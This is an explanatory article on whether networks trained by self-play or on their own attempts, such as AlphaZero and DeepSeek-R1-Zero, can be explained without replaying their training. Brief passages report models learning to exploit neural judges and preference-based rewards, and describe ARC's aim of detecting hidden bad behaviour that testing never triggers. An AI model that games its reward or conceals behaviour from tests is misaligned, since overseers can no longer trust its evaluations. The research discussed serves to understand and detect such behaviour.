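# Self-play and self-generated training data: can the resulting network be explained without replaying its training?

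## The question, and what is needed to follow it

Self-generated training data are data that a machine-learning system produces and then learns from. The best-known way to produce them is self-play, in which a network trains against, or together with, a current or earlier copy of itself. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game system, mastered chess this way, without human supervision, according to Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), who worked on extracting new chess concepts from it. Language models that reason at length before they answer, such as OpenAI's o1, owe part of their skill to a related procedure in which the model attempts a problem many times, something scores the attempts, and the model learns from them.

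Self-play and self-generated training data add a difficulty to the already hard task of explaining a neural network. Each version of the network helped make the data that shaped the next, so an explanation of the final version seems to depend on the version before it, and so on back to the network that training started from. The question is whether explaining the final network requires rerunning the whole training, or whether it is enough to have observed the training once or to examine the finished network closely.

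### Learning from a fixed dataset

A neural network is a very large arithmetic formula. It takes in numbers that represent a board position or a piece of text, and computes other numbers from them using adjustable coefficients called weights. The largest models have trillions of weights. The weights start out random, so the outputs are useless at first. Gradient descent improves the weights step by step. At each step, a loss function measures how bad the outputs are on some examples, calculus gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and every weight moves a little in its direction. The process then repeats with more examples. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment.

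After enough training steps the weights have structure, which here means organisation that makes the network behave very differently from one with random weights. Explanations of where this structure comes from usually start with the data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of influence in which patterns in the data shape the loss landscape (the loss as a function of all the weights), and the landscape shapes the course of training. Training then produces internal structure, which determines what the network does with new inputs. Part of the paper's evidence is that small language models learn pairs of neighbouring tokens first, then longer sequences, and later such things as matching nested brackets. In this account, performance on the data does not fully determine how a network computes its answers, since two networks can do equally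 well on the same training set and compute them in different ways. But the chain still starts outside the network, with a dataset that exists before training begins and does not change during it.

This is very convenient for anyone who wants an explanation. From here on, "explanation" means an account of the network's workings that allows one to predict its behaviour without relying on observed samples of that behaviour. It doesn't have to be readable by people, and could be an enormous file that only a computer can use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has posed the problem of finding such explanations most explicitly, and a much-used example comes from a critic who worked there until January 2025. GPT-2, an early language model, continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and whatever caused its result, but the network contains none of this history. *Obstacles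 in ARC's agenda* therefore argues that an explanation of GPT-2 has to take the pairing as a brute fact of the data. The essay also warns that an explanation is worthless if it accepts "the model behaves nicely whenever the prompt asks it to" as another brute fact.

In 2025 ARC still thought that a statement such as "a queen is worth nine pawns" might count as a brute fact. ARC withdrew the idea in a 2026 reply beneath *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. It now accepts brute facts only where data come from an unknown source in the world, and wants to explain everything in a purely computational system. On this view, it should be possible to work out from a chess network's mechanism how much less often it wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing out games and counting the wins.

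Self-play is therefore a hard case. A chess network trained this way learns from games played by earlier versions of itself, so the source of its training data is known.

### When the network produces the data

A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) therefore states that "the model is the policy". *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) instead treats a complete response as a single action. A rollout is one complete run of the policy on a task, such as a whole game or an attempted answer with its written reasoning. A reward is a number that scores what happened, such as 1 for a win. Reinforcement learning adjusts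 the weights to raise the expected reward. Its basic algorithm, REINFORCE, makes the actions in a rollout more probable in proportion to the reward that followed.

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, write the probability of a rollout τ under weights *w* as a product of two parts:

$$q_w(\tau) = q_{\text{env}}(\tau) \times \prod_t \pi_w(a_t \mid o_{t-1})$$

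The first part contains everything the environment contributes, including the starting situation, and training does not change it. The second part is the product of the probabilities the policy gave to each action *a* after each observation *o*, and it changes with every update. When the policy plays against a current copy of itself, both players' moves belong to the second part, and the first contains little besides the rules. A chess policy that nearly always opens with the king's pawn trains mostly on king's-pawn games. If an update shifts it to the queen's pawn, it will next train on different games.

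The training loop is the whole cycle in which the network produces data, something scores the data, and the network is updated. External input is anything that enters the loop from outside: the rules or the set of tasks, the reward, the random seed, the initial weights and any human data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe the loop as a further challenge for their own picture, because in reinforcement learning the model also shapes the data that shape it.

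The cleanest mathematics for such a loop comes from another field. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate on that ground, and so makes the default more likely. They replace the fixed data distribution of ordinary learning with a map *D*(*w*), the distribution that results when a model with weights *w* is in use. The map itself stays the same: equal weights produce equal distributions, early or late. In their notation, slightly simplified, learning by gradient descent then becomes

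$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(w_t)} \big[ \nabla \ell(z; w_t) \big]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example *z* and η the size of the step. In words, the weights at step *t*+1 are an update of the weights at step *t* on data from a distribution that itself depends on the weights at step *t*. Write *U* for the update, whatever its details, and *d* for the batch of data, and three steps look like this:

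$$w_1 = U(w_0, d_0), \quad d_0 \sim D(w_0)$$
$$w_2 = U(w_1, d_1), \quad d_1 \sim D(w_1)$$
$$w_3 = U(w_2, d_2), \quad d_2 \sim D(w_2)$$

In ordinary training, each update also depends on earlier ones, so *w*₃ depends on *w*₂. But with a fixed dataset, one can write down *d*₂ before training starts and cite it as given. In the loop, *d*₂ does not exist until *w*₂ does, *w*₂ depends on *d*₁, and *d*₁ depends on *w*₁. Many systems also store old rollouts and learn from them again. Elliott and colleagues note that the accumulated data are then a union of samples from earlier versions in the same run. The distribution at step *t* therefore depends on several sets of weights at once, which makes the regress longer but does not change its nature.

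In a toy example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster predicts the flip of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A visible feature *X* is +1 or −1, the forecast probability of heads is ½ + *wX*, and the true probability is ½ + μ*X* + ε*wX*, where ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the coin. If the forecaster refits perfectly after each round, the new weight is *w*′ = μ + ε*w*. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a weight that starts at 0 goes to 0.2, then 0.25, then 0.2625. A weight that starts at 1 goes to 0.45, then 0.3125, then about 0.278. Both approach μ/(1 − ε), about 0.267. Each weight is computed from the one before, but anyone who knows μ and ε can calculate the limit without running any rounds.

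Most loops are more complicated than this one. *D* is a simple formula here, but for a chess network it is the outcome of a great many games. Loops also don't always settle on something useful. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) surveys work in which language models trained repeatedly on generated text lose part of their range or otherwise degenerate, and in which fresh or accumulated real data can stabilize them. The amount and kind of external input a loop receives affect what it produces.

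### What "unbounded" can mean

Every real training run is finite, so the regress from version to version always ends somewhere. The worry is that explaining the final weights may take more and more computation as runs get longer. Suppose a run has *T* rounds, and its training computation includes playing the games. As *T* increases, must the computation needed to explain the final weights increase with it, up to the amount used for training?

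For the coin, the explanation need not grow with the number of rounds, *T*, because μ/(1 − ε) describes round one million as well as it describes round twenty. At the other extreme, an explanation would need information from every round, and the work of producing it would grow with *T* until it took as much computation as running the loop again. Even that might be tolerable, since it would only double the total computation.

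The length of an explanation is a misleading measure of how hard it is to find. A network with a trillion weights has a trillion after every round of training, so a list of them never gets longer, and ARC hopes for explanations of roughly that size. The work of finding one may still grow. Comparing the explanation with the rules of the game doesn't help either. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, but the explanation of some correlation on the grid might depend on one particular pattern of 250 cells, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. However, a search that uses as much computation as simulating the grid from random cells should find the pattern about as soon as the simulation does. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes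 no more computation than finding and running the model. It has no proof, only a plausible case and a lack of clear counterexamples.

Most training rounds may add nothing that an explanation needs to mention separately. Elliott and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese in a small grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it took a fixed route towards the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. These three stages summarize the run, however many updates it contained. But one agent in one small maze is weak evidence about chess, where the opponent also keeps changing.

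The amount of work an explanation takes matters because ARC wants to use explanations to find hidden unwanted behaviour. A network might behave well in every test and still contain machinery for behaving badly in circumstances that no test has produced. Sampling its behaviour will not reveal this machinery, but an explanation might. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, rests the plan on two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. If both are right, developers could in principle find hidden unwanted behaviour with a feasible amount of work. Networks that make their own data may be an exception, because their training loops can run for a very long time on very little external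 input, and each round builds on all the earlier ones.

### Replaying, following, or reading the result

Three different claims are easily confused here. The replay claim is that an explanation of the final network must re-run the training loop from its start, including the generation of all its data. The argument for it is that there is little else to base an explanation on. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal overview by a researcher at ARC, observes that a short program and a random seed completely determine AlphaZero, at least in principle. This doesn't imply that running the program is the only way to learn about its output. Replaying the training also explains nothing by itself, because it only reproduces the weights we already had and makes them no easier to understand.

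Under the follow-the-run claim, someone must observe structure as it forms during the original run and keep a record of it. No second run is needed unless nobody kept the record or the checkpoints, in which case training must be replayed. ARC's overview gives a reason from cryptography to think that observation during training may be necessary. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could learn anything from its code beyond which outputs go with which inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. This is a worst case, and the argument doesn't establish whether ordinary gradient descent ever produces anything like it.

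The finished-weights claim is that the final weights and a statement of the task are enough to explain the network. This is true in one respect, because what the network does with a given input depends on its present weights and not on how they came about. But the training history may hold clues that are very hard to recover from the weights alone. The claim also depends on what "the task" includes. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a reasoning model learned from a vast amount of human text before it made any attempts of its own, so explaining it also requires the many particular associations in that text, such as "Barack" with "Obama".

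## How a game agent produces its own training data

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in three separate runs, each starting from random weights. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a training loop simple enough to follow through one complete round.

### One round of AlphaZero

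The network takes in a position *s* and computes two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_w(s)$$

Here **p** is the policy, which lists a probability for each move. The number *v* estimates the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 is a draw and +1 is a win.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search instead of simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search explores continuations from the current position and, in training, consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation favours moves with a high probability, good results so far or few earlier visits. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position and the next simulation begins. At the end of the search, the share of visits to each move gives a new list of probabilities, **π**.

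**π** is usually better than **p**, which matters for the training loop. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that favours a move because it wins a pawn. If the simulations find a dangerous reply, later ones go to a safer move instead, and **π** shifts towards that move. The improvement can be very large. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played the network's most probable move without searching and 5,185 when it searched. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

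AlphaZero plays both sides, choosing each move at random in proportion to **π**. Some added noise makes sure that unusual moves get a try. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*. Every position in the game becomes a training example with **π** and *z* as its targets, and gradient descent adjusts the weights *w* to lower this loss:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert w \rVert^2$$

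The first term, (*z* − *v*)², is the squared error of the forecast. The middle term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those of the search. The last term, a small constant *c* times the sum of all squared weights, penalizes large weights, which helps prevent overfitting.

Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and forecast a slight advantage, *v* = 0.2. The search visited the moves 200, 560 and 40 times, so **π** is 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The player later lost, so the forecast error is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44. The cross-entropy is about 1.09, and would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. The update moves probability from the first move to the second and makes the forecast more pessimistic. The updated network guides the searches in the next games, and those searches tend to produce better targets again.

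A network learns little from searches whose results rarely differ from its initial output. To save computation, Braun used a controller that reduced search in positions where it seemed to matter less, and almost 9% of positions received an eighth of the usual amount. Relative to the computation used, the searches agreed better with very deep ones, but the networks trained on them were roughly 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than comparable networks. Braun tentatively attributes this to the shallow searches staying close to what the network already computed.

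### What enters from outside

The external input to an AlphaZero run is short enough to list:

- The rules of the game. They determine the legal moves, the position after each move and the final result. They also shape the format of the network's input and output, which for chess has room for 4,672 conceivable moves.
- A maximum game length, after which a chess game counts as a draw.
- Random numbers, which set the initial weights and then decide the noise, the moves played and the positions chosen for each update. If the program draws them all from one generator, a single seed can stand for all of them.
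- Hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before the run. They include the shape of the network, the 800 simulations, the strength of the noise and the learning rate (the size of each update), which starts at 0.2 and drops tenfold three times.

This list includes no human games, opening book or table of piece values. The twelve most popular human openings still all appeared in AlphaZero's self-play. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules and the algorithm are simple to describe, although the resulting models are large.

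DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search hyperparameters for playing strength, using a network from a preliminary run, and AlphaZero reused most of its predecessor's settings. A few of the numbers in the "short program" therefore came from earlier self-play rather than from the rules of chess. There are so few that a replay can take them as given.

### The price of a replay

The table compares AlphaZero with AlphaGo Zero's shorter run, ELF OpenGo, which is Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), and Braun's chess program, which trained on a single machine. The AlphaZero figures come from the preprint. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

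| Run | Games generated | Training steps × positions per step | Chips generating games | Chips updating weights | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4.9 million | 700,000 × 2,048 | unpublished | 64 GPUs | 3 days |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 700,000 × 4,096 | 5,000 TPUs | 64 TPUs | 9 hours |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 700,000 × 4,096 | 5,000 TPUs | 64 TPUs | 12 hours |
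| AlphaZero, Go | 21 million | 700,000 × 4,096 | 5,000 TPUs | 64 TPUs | 34 hours |
| ELF OpenGo | about 20 million | 1.5 million × about 2,000 | 2,000 GPUs | 8 GPUs | 16 days |
| Braun, chess | 3.25 million | about 408,000 × 2,048 | 8 GPUs, shared | 8 GPUs, shared | 2.5 days |

The final publication, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), changes two figures, giving 16 TPUs for the updates and 13 days for Go.

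Nearly all of this computing went into generating games. For chess, 5,000 chips ran for nine hours, or 162 million chip-seconds. The preprint gives 40 milliseconds per search, so if each chip ran one search at a time, the chips completed about 4 billion searches. That makes 92 moves per game, counting both players, which is a plausible length and suggests that the published figures are consistent. At 800 simulations per search, AlphaZero evaluated about 3.2 trillion positions to produce its data.

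The 700,000 updates used only 2.9 billion positions. As a rule of thumb, learning from a position takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it, because the calculation also has to run backwards through the network. The updates therefore took about as much computation as 9 billion evaluations, and generating the games took some 370 times more. This is a rough estimate, but ELF OpenGo divided its hardware in a similar proportion, with 250 times as many GPUs generating games as updating weights, all of the same type.

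Braun's run used fewer simulations per training position than AlphaZero's, with about 100 billion simulations for 837 million positions. By the same rule of thumb, generating the data took about 40 times as much computation as the updates. One reason for the lower ratio is that Braun's network trained on each new position about four times on average, whereas AlphaZero generated more positions than it trained on.

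A full replay of AlphaZero's training has to generate every game again. If the games, the search probabilities and the order of the training batches had been saved, one could repeat the network's updates with less than 1% of the original computing and inspect the network at any step.

More efficient algorithms don't reduce the computation needed to replay an old training run. KataGo, the open-source Go program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, a fiftyfold reduction in computation by Wu's estimate. But KataGo's training produces a different network, so recovering ELF OpenGo's weights would still require repeating ELF OpenGo's training.

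### How far back the data reach

AlphaZero always generates games with its latest weights, but each update also uses older games stored in a replay buffer. AlphaGo Zero's buffer held the most recent 500,000 games. The AlphaZero preprint doesn't give a size, and Tian and colleagues assumed the same one for their reimplementation. If they were right, each update in the chess run drew on games from roughly the previous six minutes, or 8,000 of the run's 700,000 training steps. An update therefore depends directly only on networks from that short period, but those networks were trained on earlier games, so it depends indirectly on games going back to the random start.

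Other designs train the network directly on older games. Braun's buffer grew from 600,000 positions to 20 million, about a tenth of all the positions in the run. About half of Braun's games started from archived positions of earlier games and took a branch the earlier game had not explored. A small network played first, and a larger one then learned from the same buffer, including the small network's games, until it was strong enough to take over.

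AlphaGo Zero also restricted which network could generate data. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The best network generated games in batches of 25,000, so the buffer held the last 20 batches, a tenth of the three-day run. A network that failed the test contributed no games, although training continued from its weights. The rule also made the data depend on chance, because a new network with a true winning rate of 55% would pass only about half the time, and the later games would differ depending on whether it did.

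AlphaZero dropped AlphaGo Zero's requirement that a new network beat the current best one before generating training games. Tian and colleagues trained small networks with both methods for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero version won 100 games to none. They attributed this to AlphaZero's higher throughput, since it doesn't have to wait for an evaluation match to finish.

However, an agent can beat its previous version without improving overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always learns to beat the latest opponent can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. Tian and colleagues saw a milder problem in Go. Between steps 300,000 and 400,000, their network's rating fell when it was based on matches among many saved versions, but a rating based only on matches between consecutive versions did not show the decline.

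Playing against a pool of past copies is the usual remedy. In fictitious play, a method from the game theory of the 1950s, each player chooses the best reply to the average of everything the opponent has done so far. After a thousand rounds, the first round still makes up a thousandth of that average, so every earlier round directly affects the next choice. But in a small game, a player can store just the running average and discard the individual rounds. A neural network's past strategies are harder to average into one table, so programs keep old copies of the network or train another network to imitate the mixture.

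AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the video game StarCraft II, generated training games in a league. Its main agents played against one another and against frozen copies from earlier in training, while other agents specialised in exploiting their weaknesses. A new game could therefore include a very old player. The oldest copies had learned from recorded human games, so AlphaStar's data depended indirectly on human play. Training this way requires keeping the old copies, which also helps anyone who wants to study the run later.

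### What a run leaves on record

A program that doesn't train against a pool of its earlier versions has little reason to keep them. OpenSpiel, an open-source collection of games and learning algorithms, includes a typical version of AlphaZero. It saves the weights after every update step, but usually overwrites the previous copy and keeps a separate checkpoint only at chosen intervals. It writes its settings to a configuration file and its progress to a log. It stores games in a fixed-size buffer, where new games replace the oldest.

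Developers differ even more in what they publish. DeepMind's announcement *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) offers 210 chess games against the rival program Stockfish for download, but these are test matches, not training data. Tian and colleagues released their code, their networks and the 20 million self-play games of their main run. DeepMind's papers had left out several settings, including the one that balances promising moves against unexplored ones in the search, so Tian and colleagues had to choose these themselves. They cannot reproduce their own earlier prototype, which won all 20 of its games against professional players, because they changed its code during training.

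KataGo's later training ran on volunteers' computers, so *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* estimates from the amount of training data that the total training took at least 15,881 GPU-days.

Better records would take little storage. Braun's network has 6.32 million weights, about 25 megabytes, and roughly 800 versions of it were published during the run, so all of them would fit in 20 gigabytes. The moves of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would need about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per move. The search probabilities would need more, perhaps a few hundred gigabytes, which is still very little for a project that used 5,000 TPUs.

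A complete configuration file and the seed may not be enough to repeat a run exactly. Game generation and training run at the same time on many machines, so which version of the network plays which game depends on the machines' speed, which the seed doesn't control. In OpenSpiel, for example, games that take longer to finish come from weights that are further out of date. Timing can affect even a single move when several simulations of one search run in parallel, because each starts without the results of those still in progress.

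Rounding is another source of differences. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the sum. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. GPUs split long sums among many small processors, and the order in which they combine the parts can vary from run to run. In ordinary training this changes the weights slightly, but the next batch of data is the same. In self-play, a tiny difference can change the choice between two closely rated moves somewhere among 4 billion searches. The game then continues differently, and the network learns from different data. Developers can prevent this by fixing the order of every sum and every exchange between machines, which somewhat slows training, but they have to do so in the original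 run.

A re-run that diverges from the original may still produce an equally good player. The 2018 publication reports that all of AlphaZero's independent runs reached similar strength. This is less certain for other systems. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* reports ten training runs on each of several Atari video games for MuZero, a successor that also learns to predict the effects of its moves. Its scores averaged about 210,000 in Ms. Pac-Man, with a standard deviation of 16,000, and 237,000 in Q\*bert, with a standard deviation of 193,000. The figures don't separate the effects of seeds, timing and rounding. Equally strong networks can also have different weights, and a replay that ends in different weights explains how a different network was produced.

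## How reasoning models are trained on their own attempts, and how much this adds

A chess program can learn from its own games because the rules determine who won. A language model working on an algebra problem has no opponent, but a program outside the network can check its answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses this check in place of the game result. The idea goes back at least to STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022), in which a model wrote out its reasoning on many questions and then trained on the reasoning that led to correct answers.

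DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a large and unusually well-documented example (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Its training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-weight model that had learned to predict text, and used no worked solutions written by people.

### One round with a verifier

At each training step, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, reasoning first and then giving a final result. A program compared mathematics results with the known solutions and ran tests on code. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did keeping to the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network as the judge, because in long training runs models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

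The update rule is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It compares each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the other answers to the same question. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

*G* is the number of answers in the group. The update then changes the weights *w* to increase this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_w(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

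The ratio ρ is the probability of answer *o* to question *q* under the current weights, divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. The penalty *D*<sub>KL</sub> grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy, and β sets its strength. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, a weak penalty, and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps.

Suppose a model answers a question four times with 12, 12, 15 and 9, and the correct answer is 12. Ignoring the format, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. All ratios are 1 before the first update, and without the small penalty the gradient is

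$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(\nabla\log\pi(o_1) + \nabla\log\pi(o_2) - \nabla\log\pi(o_3) - \nabla\log\pi(o_4)\big)$$

The update makes the two correct answers more probable as a whole, including any pointless remarks, and the two wrong answers less probable, including any valid steps. Over many samples, pointless remarks appear about equally often in correct and wrong answers, so the increases and decreases in their probability tend to cancel.

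The clip limits how far one batch can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, a correct answer stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more probable, and a wrong answer once it has become 20% less probable.

If only one of the four answers were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others would each get −0.58. If all four were wrong, the rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the question. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists later variants of the algorithm, including DAPO, which drops questions that no attempt solves, and Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. But no variant of this kind can learn from problems the model never solves, so the starting model must already solve some of the problems some of the time.

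DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on about 5.3 million answers that it wrote itself. It generated them in batches of 8,192, each enough for 16 steps, so it produced new training data only about 650 times. Its average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The released model, DeepSeek-R1, is a less clean example. Its training began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, followed by a stage of reinforcement learning, a round of ordinary training, and a second stage of reinforcement learning. The ordinary training used examples that included the model's own best answers, about 800,000 in all according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). The last stage also used networks trained to judge helpfulness and safety, but DeepSeek limited their preference-based rewards to the final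 400 steps because the model learned to exploit them when they were used for longer.

### Loops that also write the problems

DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through its questions, which implies that it had about 208,000 questions. *Absolute Zero* (2025) uses no such collection. Instead, one pretrained model both proposes coding tasks and solves them. To propose a task, the model reads a few earlier ones and writes a new program with an input. A code executor checks that the program runs, is safe and always gives the same output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several input-output pairs.

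*SPADE* (2026), a successor, sets the proposer's reward to one minus the solver's average success rate, so the proposer earns nothing for a task that the solver always gets right. The only seed task is the identity function, a program that returns its input unchanged. The pretrained model, the programming language, the executor and the three types of task still come from outside.

R-Zero (Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. It has no executor, so it treats an answer as correct if most of the solver's attempts agree on it. The external input is therefore the pretrained model, the instructions for the two roles and the reward formulas, and nothing outside the network checks the mathematics. *SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to AlphaZero. A language model plays multi-turn, zero-sum text games from the TextArena collection against itself,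 and the rules of each game decide the winner.

Several projects extended these designs in 2026:

- *MM-Zero* (2026) trains models that reason about images. A proposer describes a picture and writes questions, a coder writes a program that draws it, and a solver answers. The drawing software comes from outside.
- *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains search agents without curated questions and answers, but the agents still need documents to search.
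- *LongZero* (2026) applies the approach to reasoning over long texts, which the system has to generate and keep consistent with each question and answer.
- *G-Zero* (2026) covers open-ended tasks that have no verifier. A proposer looks for the model's blind spots and writes hints, and a generator learns from them. Apart from the pretrained model and the training procedure, it uses no external standard of correctness.

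All of these systems start from a model already trained on human text. "Zero data" in the papers' titles refers only to the later training.

This is the main difference from AlphaZero, which started from random weights and therefore owes all its structure to its loop. For a reasoning model, the final weights are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{base}} + \Delta w$$

and only the change Δ*w* comes from the loop. The base weights come from ordinary training on a text collection fixed in advance. Some of that text may itself come from earlier models, but the network did not write it during its own training. The regress from version to version therefore stops at the base model, and the question becomes how much Δ*w* contains.

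### How many bits the loop takes in

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from an American AI company, argues that the loop can take in only about one bit of information per attempt. In the basic algorithm, the update after an attempt is

$$g = \text{Adv} \times \nabla \log \pi_w(\tau)$$

where τ is the attempt and Adv is its advantage. The gradient on the right depends only on the network and the text it happened to write. Given the history so far, the verifier affects the update only through the single number Adv. The update therefore can't carry more information about the reward function *R* than Adv does:

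$$I(g; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{Adv})$$

*I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and *H* is entropy, the average number of bits needed to record a value. For a reward that is either 0 or 1, *H* is at most one bit. By this count, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, or roughly 0.7 megabytes. Text prediction instead provides a signal at every token, and encoding typical text using a language model's predictions takes about one bit per token. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so the base model had access to millions of times more information.

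A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit per attempt. If a model succeeds in 10% of its attempts, the reward has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, and if it never succeeds, it learns nothing. The limit would be somewhat higher for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reward also covered format. Thinking Machines notes that the argument may apply only to policy-gradient methods, since an algorithm that also learns to predict its surroundings could extract much more from each attempt. A blog post, *sft v rl* (2025), adds that rewards for individual tokens would let the limit grow with the length of the attempt. The limit also doesn't apply to AlphaZero, because its search produces a full list of move probabilities as a training target for every position.

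If this argument is right, adjusting a small number of weights should be enough for this kind of training. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a model and trains only a pair of thin matrices added beside each weight matrix. At its smallest setting, it adds 3 million weights to Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion. Thinking Machines trained this version on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, which provided at most 320,000 bits of information. It reached the same peak performance as a version in which all the weights were trained.

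In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, stored in 26 bytes, which adjust a 7.6-billion-weight Qwen model through fixed random matrices. The model made 90,000 attempts at 7,500 school mathematics problems, with four attempts per problem in each of three passes. Training raised the share of test problems it solved from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83%.

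The size of that gain is uncertain, because another comparison in the same paper puts the untrained model at 88.2%. The results on harder mathematics are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every weight. Llama models needed around ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for similar results, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Morris and colleagues, who tested only mathematics, suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

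*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, suggests why a reward carrying so few bits can have such a large effect. Predicting text provides far more information, but most of it is irrelevant to solving a given problem, while the reward depends only on success. This small correction is enough because the language model already has its language and knowledge.

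### Which weights change

Ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust all of a model's weights, but it leaves many unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86%. Supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

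Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a training run but froze every weight that had stayed the same the first time. The new model scored 72.2% on a mathematics test, slightly better than the original's 69.8%, and all its weights matched the original's to within 0.0001. Training only the remaining weights therefore seems to be sufficient, although it took a complete run to identify them.

The change is not compact in other respects. The 14% of weights that changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero still amount to about 94 billion numbers. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined closely, the changed weights were scattered through nearly every matrix, and the change to each matrix had nearly full rank, so no small set of directions accounts for it. LoRA's success shows that a compact change can work about as well, but not that ordinary training produces a compact change.

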